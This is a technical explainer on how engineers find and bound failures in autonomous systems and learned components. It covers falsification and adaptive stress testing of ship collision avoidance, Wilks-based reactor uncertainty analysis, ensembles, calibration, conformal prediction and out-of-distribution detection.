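Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance system can fail in 200 unrelated ways, each with a probability of one in 100,000 per encounter. The system also fails when another ship circles the vessel twice at full speed, which practically never happens. Falsification may find the circling failure and stop. A search for the most likely failure finds one of the 200. Neither method gives the total failure probability, which is about one in 500 per encounter.

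Falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability of failure can also serve the other two aims, finding failures and identifying the likeliest one, because the estimator has to find failures to do its work. Estimating the probability usually takes more runs than finding a single failure, since importance sampling needs many examples to learn where failures lie. An assessor deciding whether to accept a ship needs the probability, but a developer repairing an early version may need only one good counterexample.

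### Searching with an optimiser

Engineers can treat falsification as an optimisation problem once they have a number that falls as the system gets closer to failing. The robustness score, such as the reactor's smallest margin to its 5% power-tilt limit, is a natural choice.

Suppose engineers divide a 48-hour run into hourly steps and allow five levels of demand in each. There are 5⁴⁸, or about 3.6 × 10³³, possible schedules. Simulated annealing, one of the methods that Corso and colleagues survey, searches them as follows:

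1. Start with a random schedule, simulate it and calculate the score.
2. Change the schedule slightly and simulate it again.
3. If the new score is negative, stop and report the schedule.
4. If the new score is lower than the old one, continue from the new schedule. If it is higher by Δ, continue from the new schedule with probability e^(−βΔ), and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Increase β and repeat from step 2.

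The search sometimes accepts a schedule with a higher score, because otherwise it could get stuck where every small change raises the score, even though a very different schedule would break the limit. It accepts a rise of 0.2 percentage points 37% of the time when β is 5 and 2% of the time when β is 20.

The method needs only a score for each run from the simulator, so it works on a controller whose supplier keeps the code secret. When a requirement combines metres with degrees, however, the quantity with the larger numbers may dominate the score. Engineers can rescale both, but they need to know the ranges beforehand. Like subset simulation, the search gets no guidance if the score stays well within the safe range until the moment of failure.

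According to Corso and colleagues, the biggest drawback is that the number of possible sequences of disturbances grows exponentially with the length of the run. Some methods therefore build a run step by step. Path-planning methods grow a tree of partial runs and reuse the promising ones, although many need a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward, produces a rule for choosing the next disturbance based on the current situation. It handles long runs and random events, but it can need many simulations and its training can be fragile.

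### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that likelihood matters because in many settings a failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane too late for any driver or program to avoid it.

The learned tester plays against the system under test. Its state is the state of the simulation, such as the positions and speeds of all the ships. Its action is the next disturbance x, for example another ship's change of course. With s for the current state, the reward is

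- R_E, a fixed reward, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how close the run came to a failure;
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step.

The logarithm penalizes unlikely disturbances. Adding the logarithms over a run gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the tester with the highest total has found the most likely path to failure, as long as R_E is large enough that any failure scores higher than none. The tester uses the miss distance d to judge which of two runs without a failure came closer to one.

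Suppose another ship's change of course in each step follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 5°. Compared with a straight course, six turns of 5° in the same direction lower the log-likelihood by 6 × 5²/(2 × 5²) = 3. One turn of 30° and five steps straight ahead lower it by 30²/(2 × 5²) = 18. Both paths end on the same heading, but the gradual one is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as likely under this model.

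At sea that ranking may be backwards. Under the collision regulations, a ship should make one clear turn, so a competent crew is more likely to turn 30° at once than in six small steps. The error comes from treating each step as independent of the one before, as Lee and colleagues do. The failure ranked most likely is only the most likely under the disturbance model, so engineers need to check that model against recorded traffic before they use the ranking to decide what to repair.

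Some simulators don't expose their internal state. For these, Lee and colleagues let the tester choose only the seed of the random number generator at each step. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the tester can return to a promising point in a run by replaying the seeds that led to it from the start.

A differential version of the method compares an updated system with its predecessor. It runs both in parallel simulations and rewards the tester for disturbances that make the new system fail but not the old one. This would suit a retrained network, whose response may have changed for any input. It also removes some unavoidable failures, because the old system succeeded in every reported case. It will not find flaws that both systems share.

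### From aircraft to ferries

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They searched for near mid-air collisions involving two or three aircraft, compared the prototypes with the older system, and reported the results to the development team.

An early maritime study, *Use of Falsification to Find Rare Failure Modes* (He, Stilwell and colleagues, 2022), used falsification without reinforcement learning. It compared several search methods on a ship's collision-avoidance algorithm and reported potential advantages for the cross-entropy method, which draws random scenarios, keeps the worst, fits a probability distribution to them, and draws the next batch from that distribution. A single normal distribution can settle on one dangerous region or straddle two. A mixture of several normal distributions is more likely to find separate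 regions, and it can represent inputs that are dangerous only in combination.

*Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* (Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel) stress-tests an earlier version of the navigation system of milliAmpere 2, a small passenger ferry in Trondheim. The ferry follows a fixed route and avoids other boats only by changing speed, up to 1.2 m/s. A learned tester steered one or two boats and added noise to the positions sent to the ferry's software. In 50,000 runs with a fast boat, a tester with access to the simulation's state caused 4,493 collisions (9.0%). A tester without that access, which controlled only the random seeds, caused 4,035 (8.1%), so hiding the state made little difference.

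In most of the collisions in the early searches, a boat rammed the stationary ferry. Vatle and colleagues did not consider these failures of collision avoidance, so they changed the definition to require that the ferry was moving. The new definition excludes these collisions, but it would also exclude those in which the ferry stopped directly in front of a ship too heavy to stop in time.

Some of the remaining collisions are hardly fairer to the ferry. In one, a boat heading almost due west turned almost due south, towards the ferry, seven seconds before impact. At its impact speed of 4.59 m/s, the boat would cover 32 m in seven seconds, while the ferry could cover at most about 8 m. The ferry's tracking system also updated the boat's position only every four seconds. Vatle and colleagues describe such behaviour as irrational, yet conclude that the results increase confidence in the ferry.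 That conclusion is hard to support until someone separates the collisions the ferry could have avoided from the rest.

### A learned tester with two ships

An earlier stress-testing method with a single hostile ship had found only near-collisions. Sitorus and colleagues gave their tester two ships to steer and connected the models by co-simulation. When the ship under test is in danger, it halves its throttle and turns a fixed angle to starboard, but it can respond to only one ship at a time. Sitorus and colleagues knew about this weakness beforehand, so they mainly studied how well the tester exploits it.

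The tester steers the two hostile ships by setting up to five waypoints for each, rather than by controlling their rudders directly. It can set a new waypoint only when the ship comes within 300 m of its current one. Each new leg may deviate by at most 30°, and the ship must keep moving towards its destination. These limits discourage jerky paths and open pursuit, which earlier testers tended to produce if they adjusted a ship's motion at short, fixed intervals.

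The reward also differs from that of the original method. The tester loses reward if a run ends without a collision, and it loses more the farther apart the ships finish. During the run, it gains reward for aiming at an interception course and loses reward for changing the waypoint angle sharply. No term measures how often real ships make such turns. The search therefore finds collisions that involve gradual turns, which are not necessarily the most likely collisions.

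Sitorus and colleagues trained testers with three learning methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version of PPO with a memory of earlier observations, and soft actor-critic (SAC). The memory might help because the tester can observe only part of each model's state in the co-simulation. Each training run took 10 million steps on 100 traffic cases, including head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. The scores below are the number of those cases in which the trained tester caused a collision with the ship under test.

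| Method | Scores in five training runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with memory | 68, 64, 65, 68, 69 | 66.8% | 2.2 | 5.4 days |
| PPO | 58, 68, 66, 63, 71 | 65.2% | 5.0 | 6.0 days |
| SAC | 54, 57, 51, 43, 54 | 51.8% | 5.4 | 7.1 days |

Eleven of the 15 runs took more than five days on 64 processor cores. Both forms of PPO clearly beat SAC, but their mean scores differ from each other by only 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.4. The best run came from PPO without memory. PPO with memory gave steadier scores, but with only five runs each, two equally variable methods would show a difference in spread at least this large about one time in seven, assuming normally distributed scores.

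The testers were also scored on the same 100 cases they trained on, so they may have learned those encounters instead of a general way to cause collisions. Testing them on new cases would show whether they had. Sitorus and colleagues report no comparison with random waypoints. If random waypoints caused collisions in 50 of the cases, for example, the five days of training would have added much less than it appears from the table.

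A score of 68% means that two ships under hostile control, starting from encounters arranged to bring the vessels close together, could hit a ship steered by a deliberately simple system in 68 of 100 cases. None of these figures is a collision rate at sea, because ordinary ships try to avoid collisions and most voyages contain no such encounter.

### When the system changes and the tester does not

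In the study's most informative experiment, Sitorus and colleagues reversed the tested ship's evasive turn from starboard to port and ran the trained tester against it without further training. The tester's score fell from 68% to 19%. They then trained it for another 10 million steps, with each run using either version of the ship at random, and the score rose to 55%.

Retraining the tester shows that much of the apparent improvement from turning to port arose because the old tester had been trained on a ship that turned the other way. Someone who saw only the first two numbers might conclude that the change had prevented most of the collisions. Developers could easily make the same mistake after a software update if the old tester finds fewer failures in the new version and they take the drop as proof that their repair worked.

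The remaining gap between 68% and 55% does not show that turning to port is safer, because the retrained tester had to learn two behaviours. Its reported score was 55% on both versions, so its score on the original ship had fallen too. A fair comparison would require training new testers for each version, with equal computing time and several runs each. Continuing to train on the original ship alone for 4 million steps raised the score only from 68% to 70%, or two more cases out of 100.

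### Testing without a right answer

A simulator can detect when two ships collide, but someone usually has to label a camera image before engineers can check whether a detector is wrong. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a label by comparing two outputs. Engineers change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, and they count any change in the answer as a failure. For example, a detector that finds a worker in a picture of an orchard row should still find the worker when the picture is tilted by 2°.

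*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) applied this to vision-language models, which process images and text together and might help underwater robots recognise rubbish. The study tested two models, BLIP and CLIP, on 30 still images that BLIP had classified correctly. It altered the images in six ways: rotation by up to 5°, zooming by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, stronger contrast, slightly lower resolution, a slant, and a sideways shift of up to 3%.

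The search has two goals: to change the picture as little as possible and to change the model's answer as much as possible. With θⱼ for the setting of change j, θⱼⁿ for the value that leaves the picture alone and θⱼᵐᵃˣ for the largest permitted deviation, the size of the alteration is

Σ |θⱼⁿ − θⱼ| / θⱼᵐᵃˣ.

A rotation of 3° combined with a zoom of 1.15 gives 3/5 + 0.15/0.3 = 1.1. An evolutionary algorithm combines and mutates promising sets of changes and keeps those with the best trade-offs between the two goals.

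Yousaf and colleagues compared this guided search with one that made random changes, running each ten times per image. Guidance helped much more with CLIP than with BLIP. For CLIP, the guided search found significantly better trade-offs on 16 images and the random search on one, with no clear difference on 13. For BLIP, the guided search did significantly better on 11 images and the random search on seven, with no clear difference on 12.

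The guided search was better than random search at finding small changes that caused errors. Of the single-change results it returned for BLIP, 92.8% altered the model's count of at least one kind of object, compared with 37.8% of random single changes. A robot's error rate in use could be far lower than these percentages, because its camera's tilt and zoom are not chosen to cause errors.

Some of the "errors" may also be correct answers. Zooming in by 1.3 without enlarging the frame leaves only about 59% of the original area in view, so a fish near the edge may be gone. Zooming alone accounted for 38.1% of the violations that the guided search found in BLIP, the largest share of any change or combination. Someone would need to check how many of those pictures still contained the same objects. For CLIP, the study counted changes of one percentage point or more in the model's confidence as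 violations, but such a small change might not affect what a robot does.

Metamorphic tests also miss consistent errors. A detector passes if it overlooks a crouching worker in both the original and the tilted picture. For the ship, engineers could rotate an encounter by 90°, including wind and current, and expect the same passing distance. They could not expect the same behaviour if they mirrored the encounter, because the collision regulations treat port and starboard differently.

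### Implausible and unavoidable failures

A search with too few constraints finds failures that don't need fixing, such as when the boats rammed the stationary ferry. Corso and colleagues describe several ways to constrain the search, including penalizing unlikely disturbances and traffic violations by other road users.

Limits on what a tester may try can also hide real dangers. A tester that allowed only textbook turns would never try the improper port turns recorded off eastern Japan. Engineers can run the search twice, once limited to recorded behaviour and once with wider limits, and keep the results separate. They should usually fix failures from the narrower search first.

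A plausible failure may still be one that no controller could have prevented. Engineers can check by replaying the other ships' movements from an earlier moment and trying every manoeuvre the ship can physically make. If any manoeuvre avoids the collision, the controller could have prevented it. If none does, they should start the replay earlier, because the controller may have made the collision unavoidable by turning too late or stopping in the wrong place. This check keeps the other ships' movements fixed, although real crews might have responded differently to a better manoeuvre.

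### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that falsification generally cannot prove that a system has no failures. The rule of three does not help either, because a search chooses each run based on earlier results instead of sampling real use at random. Ten thousand runs concentrated in a small part of the range may provide little evidence about the rest.

The tester may also have been unable to cause a failure at all. The ship study includes a calculation for this. Let r be the position of the ship under test relative to the hostile ship, v its velocity and u the hostile ship's speed. If the ship under test keeps its course, the two can meet only if

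(v·v − u²)t² + 2(r·v)t + r·r = 0

has a solution at some future time t. Suppose the ship travels north at 6 knots and a hostile ship capable of 4 knots starts two nautical miles due east. The equation becomes 20t² + 4 = 0, which has no solution, so the hostile ship can never catch up. If it starts three miles further north, the equation is 20t² − 36t + 13 = 0, and the ships can meet after half an hour.

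In two of their 100 cases, Sitorus and colleagues found that none of the three testers could reach the ship, for reasons like these. Counting such cases as successes makes the collision-avoidance system look better than it is. In three other cases, the result depended on the learning method. PPO without memory found no collision in one case where both other methods did, and SAC found none in another where both forms of PPO did. In the third, the ship under test was much faster than the others, and only SAC caused a collision, by steering far ahead of it and then turning sharply. An assessor using any one of the methods alone would have recorded at least one of these three dangerous cases as safe.

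Engineers can measure how well a search works by planting known faults in a copy of the system. If one training run finds a planted fault 70% of the time, three independent runs will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. That figure applies to faults about as hard to find as the planted one, and it assumes that the simulator can produce the failure.

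## Uncertainty analysis of models and learned components

A simulated encounter gives a single passing distance, such as 500 m, from inputs that nobody knows exactly. If the ship must stay 200 m away, its margin in that run is 300 m. Uncertainty analysis estimates how far the real margin could be from 300 m.

Most safety margins allow for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains however much data engineers collect, such as the strength of the next gust. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing exactly how tightly a hull turns, and more evidence can reduce it.

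### From a radar reading to a safety margin

Suppose the two ships will pass in ten minutes. Radar measures the other ship's position and speed, a learned model forecasts its track, and a hull model predicts how the ship under test will turn. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of error i, and let cᵢ be the change in the margin for each unit of that error. If the errors are small and independent, the standard deviation of the margin is

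σ = √(Σ cᵢ²σᵢ²).

With invented but plausible figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Source of error | Standard deviation | Effect on the margin | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured position | 30 m | 30 m | Mostly aleatoric |
| Measured speed | 0.2 m/s | 120 m | Mostly aleatoric |
| Hull model | 5% of an 800 m turn | 40 m | Epistemic |
| Learned forecast | 90 m | 90 m | Both |

The combined standard deviation is 158 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a predicted margin of 300 m leaves about a 3% chance that the actual margin is negative. The speed error contributes most because it accumulates for 600 seconds. Halving it would reduce the combined standard deviation to 119 m, while a perfect hull model would only reduce it to 153 m.

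The forecast probably uses the measured speed as an input, so the two errors are not independent. If they always rise and fall together, they add up to 210 m, which brings the total to 216 m and raises the chance of a negative margin to about 8%.

A 3% chance of passing too close means different things depending on where the uncertainty comes from. If it all came from gusts and sensor noise, about three in 100 such encounters would be too close. If it all came from the hull model, whose error is the same on every voyage, there would be a 97% chance that none of the encounters was too close and a 3% chance that all of them were. A sea trial could settle whether it was none or all, but it could not remove the uncertainty caused by gusts.

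A single standard deviation is also a poor description of some forecasts. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) recommends considering uncertainty in every part of the forecast, including the other ship's destination, intended manoeuvre and response to traffic, because these can lead to several plausible futures. If a ship may turn either way, the average of the forecasts runs straight ahead, where the ship is least likely to go.

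Another approach sets hard limits on the errors instead of giving them probabilities. The controller in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* treats a relative velocity as dangerous if it could lead to a collision for any error within those limits. For a safety circle with a radius of 200 m at a distance of 1,000 m, the dangerous directions extend 11.5° to either side. Allowing for a position error of up to 100 m widens this to 17.5°. This protects the ship only while the real errors stay within the limits, and wide limits make it turn away from traffic it could pass safely.

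### Best estimate plus uncertainty

The square-root formula assumes that the margin changes almost in proportion to each error. In a reactor accident it may not, because a slightly larger pipe break can change when the water starts to boil. Nuclear engineers therefore run the accident code many times with randomly chosen inputs. They call this method best estimate plus uncertainty, in contrast to older analyses that used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It has four steps:

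1. Choose a code that predicts the accident as realistically as possible, and list its uncertain inputs, such as the heat left in the fuel or the delay before a pump starts.
2. Give each input a probability distribution, usually based on engineering judgement.
3. Draw a random value for every input, run the code, and repeat.
4. Compare the highest result with the safety limit.

United States rules require a "high probability" that the reactor stays within limits such as 1,204 °C for the metal cladding around the fuel. Analysts commonly interpret this as 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results are within the limit. They calculate the number of simulation runs needed using a formula by statistician Samuel Wilks, which the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological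 contamination* (2017).

Let Q be the unknown 95th percentile of the results. A random run falls below Q with probability 0.95, so all N runs fall below it with probability 0.95ᴺ. Otherwise, the highest result is a valid upper bound for Q. The chance that the bound is too low is 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.0510 for 58 runs and 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485 for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that gives 95% confidence. The same arithmetic applies to 59 tests without a failure.

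Using the second-highest result requires more runs, because this bound is too low if no run exceeds Q or if exactly one does:

0.95ᴺ + N × 0.05 × 0.95ᴺ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

With 93 independent runs, the probability that fewer than two results exceed the 95th percentile is 0.04998, so the second-highest result is an upper bound on that percentile with at least 95% confidence. With 92 runs, the probability is 0.0521, which is slightly too high. Using the second-highest of 93 results makes the bound less dependent on one extreme result than using the highest of 59, which meets the same criterion. For the 99th percentile, the highest of 299 results gives an upper bound with 95% confidence.

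The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs, and engineers don't need to know the shape of the output distribution. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* assumes only that the distribution is continuous. However, the runs must be independent, the input distributions must be right, and engineers must fix the number of runs beforehand and keep every result. If they discard runs in which the code crashed, they may discard the worst accidents. An error that all 59 runs share, such as a wrong equation for boiling, does not widen the spread of the results unless engineers include it as an uncertain input. Validation uncertainty from comparisons with test facilities can help them decide how much uncertainty to give that input.

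### How much can 59 runs miss?

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, replaced the reactor code with random numbers from a known distribution, whose 95th percentile is about 27.7. They drew 1,000 sets of 59 numbers. The maximum was above the percentile in about 940 sets, close to the expected 952. But the maximums ranged from 22 to 132, so two competent analysts could report very different safety margins for the same plant. If a regulator repeats an analysis independently, there is a 50% chance the new maximum is higher than the first.

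Pál and Makai then imagined a device with 2,500 possible states, 25 of which broke a safety limit. They repeated the 59-run analysis 100 times, and 55 of the analyses included no unsafe state. With 458 runs per analysis, this happened only once. These results are consistent with the 59-run rule, which permits up to 5% of states to exceed the bound, because only 1% of the device's states were unsafe. However, 59 acceptable runs do not show that the device has no unsafe states.

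The same problem would arise with a learned reactor controller. The safest network that Beja-Battais and colleagues ran alone broke the power-tilt limit in 2.2% of runs. A network with that failure rate would have a 27% chance of getting through 59 independent runs without breaking the limit.

Wilks' formula takes a different form when several quantities have limits, as Pál and Makai (2005) point out in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*. Their later paper gives an example with 100 runs and two quantities, each of which exceeds its limit in two runs, with no overlap. Analysed separately, each quantity is within its limit in at least 93.8% of conditions, with 95% confidence. But the device is safe only when both quantities are within their limits, and because four runs fail that test, the lower bound drops to 91.1% at the same confidence. Pál and Makai therefore recommend counting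 the runs in which every limit holds. At least 99 of 100 runs must pass to show, with 95% confidence, that the device is safe in at least 95% of conditions.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Many learned components give an answer without any measure of its uncertainty. Lee and colleagues report that the variance of their rod-control model's results fell about 500-fold between their smallest and largest training sets, a roughly 22-fold fall in standard deviation. The largest training set also eliminated errors of more than 10% in final power in the tested conditions. These figures describe the spread between simulated runs, so an operator can't use them to judge how uncertain the model is about a particular command. Lee and colleagues state that their work does not yet cover uncertainty quantification.

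An ensemble estimates this uncertainty by training several models and comparing their answers. Suppose each of M networks predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for the distance to a person. With μ̄ for the average of their means, the total variance is

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The average of the networks' predicted variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by camera noise. The disagreement between their predicted means represents epistemic uncertainty, because networks trained on plenty of relevant data should agree.

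Networks can also give similar estimates that are all wrong. Suppose five networks in the orchard machine learned to estimate distance from how tall people appear, using images of adults about 1.8 m tall. A child 1.2 m tall standing 4 m away appears as tall as such an adult at 6 m. The networks might estimate 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2 m. The standard deviation of these estimates is only 0.16 m, but their average is 2 m too far.

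How much the spread between networks understates their error depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If each network's error has a standard deviation of 1 m and the correlation between any two networks is 0.9, the spread is about √0.1 = 0.32 m. The error of a five-network average has a standard deviation of √(0.9 + 0.1/5) = 0.96 m, three times the spread. Adding more networks hardly helps, because averaging reduces only the part of the error that they don't share.

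In *Data-driven uncertainty-aware seakeeping prediction of the Delft 372 catamaran*, Palma, Serani and Diez (2025) used two ensembles of data-driven models to predict how a 3 m scale model of a catamaran moves in waves in a towing tank. The first ensemble contained 100 models with different settings, such as how much past data each model used. Its uncertainty bands were too narrow, and Palma and colleagues warn that they would lead users to trust the model too much. The second contained nine models with the same settings, each trained on a different tank run. Its bands almost always included the measurements, and its average predictions were also more accurate.

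The successful bands, however, extended four standard deviations to either side, which would cover 99.99% of results in a normal distribution. The fact that they included nearly all the measurements therefore does not show that a 95% band would be accurate. All the models were linear, and they reproduced the slow changes in the hull's resistance but not the fast ones, although vibration of the test rig accounted for some of these.

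Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over a model's parameters and update it with the training data. A Gaussian process can do this exactly, but a large neural network needs an approximation. A common one, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of a trained network, repeats the prediction many times, and uses the spread of the predictions to estimate uncertainty. It takes less computation to train than an ensemble because it needs only one network, but every version of that network was trained on the same data.

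### Measuring calibration

A component is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Its 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, and when it reports a 90% probability that a person is present, a person should be there in 90% of cases. For n intervals from lᵢ to uᵢ and true values yᵢ, testers measure

coverage = (number of cases with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / n.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-aware short-term roll prediction for unmanned surface vehicles via multi-task learning*, measured this for a boat about 7 m long. Their network forecasts the boat's roll angle up to two seconds ahead, about one full roll. It divides the range from −15° to +15° into 40 bins and gives each bin a probability. To form an interval, the method selects the most probable bins until they reach the required total. Li and colleagues compared it with two models that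 assume a fixed shape for the distribution:

| Method | 80% intervals | 90% intervals | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability bins | 81.5% | 89.5% | 94.0% |
| Normal distribution | 68.6% | 80.0% | 87.1% |
| Student's t-distribution | 63.6% | 74.6% | 82.7% |

The t-distribution's 95% intervals failed to contain the true angle 17.3% of the time, more than three times the expected 5%. A helicopter drone that used them to decide when to land would encounter far more unexpected motion than its designers had planned for.

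The intervals from the bins were much better on average, but their coverage has a reported standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences between three runs. Three coverage figures averaging 94% can't vary that much, because none can exceed 100%. The standard deviation more likely describes differences between individual forecasts, in which case coverage was far below 94% for some of them.

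The bins also cannot represent a roll beyond ±15°. Li and colleagues chose these limits because the recorded angles stayed within them, and they regard larger angles as too rare to be statistically representative. If a wave rolls the boat to 25°, the probabilities must still add up to 100% between −15° and +15°. Whether the network spreads them out or puts nearly all of them in one bin, every interval it can produce will exclude the true angle.

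Coverage alone is not enough to judge a method, because an interval from −90° to +90° would almost always contain the roll angle but be useless. Testers therefore also report how wide the intervals are or how far the true values fall outside them. In the roll study, the true angle fell outside the bins' 95% intervals by an average of 0.071°, counting hits as zero. Only 6% of cases were misses, so the average miss was about 1.2°.

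To check detection probabilities, testers group predictions by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size, so it can hide a small but dangerous group. If 900 images have 99% confidence and 99% are correct, while 100 dusty images have 90% confidence and only 60% are correct, the calibration error is 3%. Testers should report the result for dusty images separately.

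### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects a component's uncertainty by using its errors on examples that it did not see in training. The developers of the orchard machine could apply it to the predicted distance to a person:

1. Keep 199 examples out of the training data, each from a different encounter with a person.
2. For each one, calculate the predicted distance minus the true distance. A positive error is dangerous because the person is closer than predicted.
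3. Sort the errors and take the 190th smallest.
4. Subtract it from every new prediction.

If the 190th error is 0.8 m and the machine must stop for people within 4 m, it should stop whenever it predicts a distance of less than 4.8 m.

The reasoning does not assume any particular shape for the error distribution. If the next error and the 199 calibration errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. Ignoring ties, it is no larger than the 190th smallest calibration error if its rank is 190 or lower, which has a probability of 190/200 = 95%. For n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, the required rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

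This guarantee is weaker than the one from Wilks' rule because the 95% is an average over all the sets of calibration examples that developers might have collected. In about 46% of such sets, the 190th error gives a bound with true coverage below 95%. To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 95%, developers would need the 195th error. Very low miss rates also require a lot of data. A bound that misses at most once in 10,000 cases requires at least 9,999 calibration errors.

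Road-vehicle research gives the closest comparison for a work machine that must predict movement. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) forecasts vehicle positions up to five seconds ahead using both an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. Conformal prediction brought the coverage of both methods close to the 95% target.

Forecasts over time need extra care because successive errors on the same track resemble one another. Developers could calibrate each time step separately and divide the permitted miss rate between the steps. With 20 steps and a 5% total, each step may miss only 0.25% of the time, which requires at least 399 calibration tracks. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that such bounds can be too cautious, and instead gives each track a single score. If that score is the track's largest weighted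 error, 199 tracks are enough for a 95% bound on all 20 steps together.

### Storms, faults and average guarantees

Conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, which fails when conditions change. If developers collect calibration errors in summer and the machine operates in winter, low sun and wet lenses may make large errors more common. The next error is then more likely to rank among the largest, and the 190th calibration error no longer gives 95% coverage.

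The roll study shows that milder conditions can also increase a network's error. Li and colleagues trained their network on waves from the side, in which the boat leaned by 3.2° on average, and tested it in two other conditions. Without a correction for changes in the average lean, its root-mean-square error was 2.47° in waves of similar severity from another direction and 2.72° in a calmer sea, where the average lean was only 0.5°. Correcting for the lean reduced these errors to 2.07° and 1.34°, because the network had partly learned how the boat leaned on the training trip.

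Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to coverage averaged over all cases, which *Compact Conformal Subgraphs* (2026) calls marginal coverage. Suppose 2% of a ship's encounters happen in storms, and its distance bounds are correct in 96.5% of calm encounters but only 20% of storm encounters. Average coverage is then 0.98 × 96.5% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 95%. This meets a 95% guarantee, although the bounds are wrong in 80% of storm encounters, when the crew needs them most. If storms make up 30% of encounters the following winter, average coverage drops to about 74%.

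A detector might be failing in only one of every 1,000 cases used to calibrate the uncertainty bounds on a reactor's xenon estimate. The bounds could then be wrong every time a detector fails and still cover more than 95% of all cases.

Conformalized quantile regression lets the prediction interval widen in difficult conditions, and *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) uses it for road vehicles. The method can improve coverage in a storm if the model has learned to associate storms with larger prediction errors, but the formal guarantee still applies only to average coverage across all conditions.

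Calibrating storms separately gives a guarantee for storms as a group, if developers have enough data. A 95% bound needs at least 19 independent examples, and with only 19, the bound is the largest error. Simulation can supply some of these examples. *Learning Response-Statistic Shifts and Parametric Roll Episodes from Wave--Vessel Time Series* (2026) uses detailed flow calculations to simulate three severe sea states, with 49 random runs for each. Some runs include parametric roll, in which passing waves repeatedly change a hull's stability until it rolls heavily. Its learned model reproduced the onset and growth of these episodes in runs withheld from training. However, a bound based on errors in these runs does not cover differences between the simulator and the real sea, and 49 runs per sea state may not include rarer behaviour.

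### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

An out-of-distribution detector warns when current conditions differ from the training data, so that neither the ship nor its crew relies on the usual uncertainty figures. The detector can miss unfamiliar conditions or raise false alarms in familiar ones. Adjusting its threshold to reduce one error rate increases the other.

*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) presents a detector for unfamiliar vessel states, built from two neural networks. One uses the last 60 seconds of a vessel's motion and controls to predict the next 60. The other, an autoencoder, compresses each predicted state into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the state from them. Because the autoencoder was trained only on normal operation, it should reconstruct unfamiliar states badly. The detector raises an alarm if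 the reconstruction error is more than three standard deviations above its average in training.

Isaku and colleagues tested the method on five simulated vessels, from a 1.6 m underwater vehicle to a 175 m container ship. They added two-minute disturbances: noise in the measured position, rudder angles of 40° to 50°, or a stronger current. The table shows the false-alarm rate at a threshold that detects about 95% of abnormal states, with ranges covering different noise levels and rudder angles.

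| Vessel | Position noise | Extreme rudder angle | Stronger current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariner (cargo ship) | 8–17% | 5–25% | Not tested |
| Container ship | Not tested | 11–25% | Not tested |
| Remus 100 (underwater) | 1–3% | 3–35% | 0.3% |
| NPS AUV (underwater) | 1–6% | Not tested | 0.01% |
| Otter (surface) | 2–4% | Not tested | 0.05% |

Larger faults were not always easier to detect. For the Remus 100, the false-alarm rate rose from 3% at a rudder angle of 40° to 35% at 50°. The Mariner's false-alarm rate was also about 35% in manoeuvres with a normal rudder angle of 30°, probably because a sharp but legitimate turn resembles a fault. A ship may need such a turn to avoid a collision, so a false alarm could distract its crew during the manoeuvre.

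The excellent results for currents may be less impressive than they look. The simulated current was close to 0.5 m/s in training and 0.65 m/s in the disturbances. Isaku and colleagues list current speed among the control data that the detector receives, so the detector may have recognised the new current partly from that value rather than from the vessel's motion. On a real ship, the current varies much more in normal operation and is harder to measure.

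The table also uses thresholds chosen after the abnormal test data were available. An operator can't set a threshold to catch 95% of faults that nobody has seen yet. The three-standard-deviation threshold avoids this problem because it uses only normal data, but its detection rate for a new kind of fault is still unknown.

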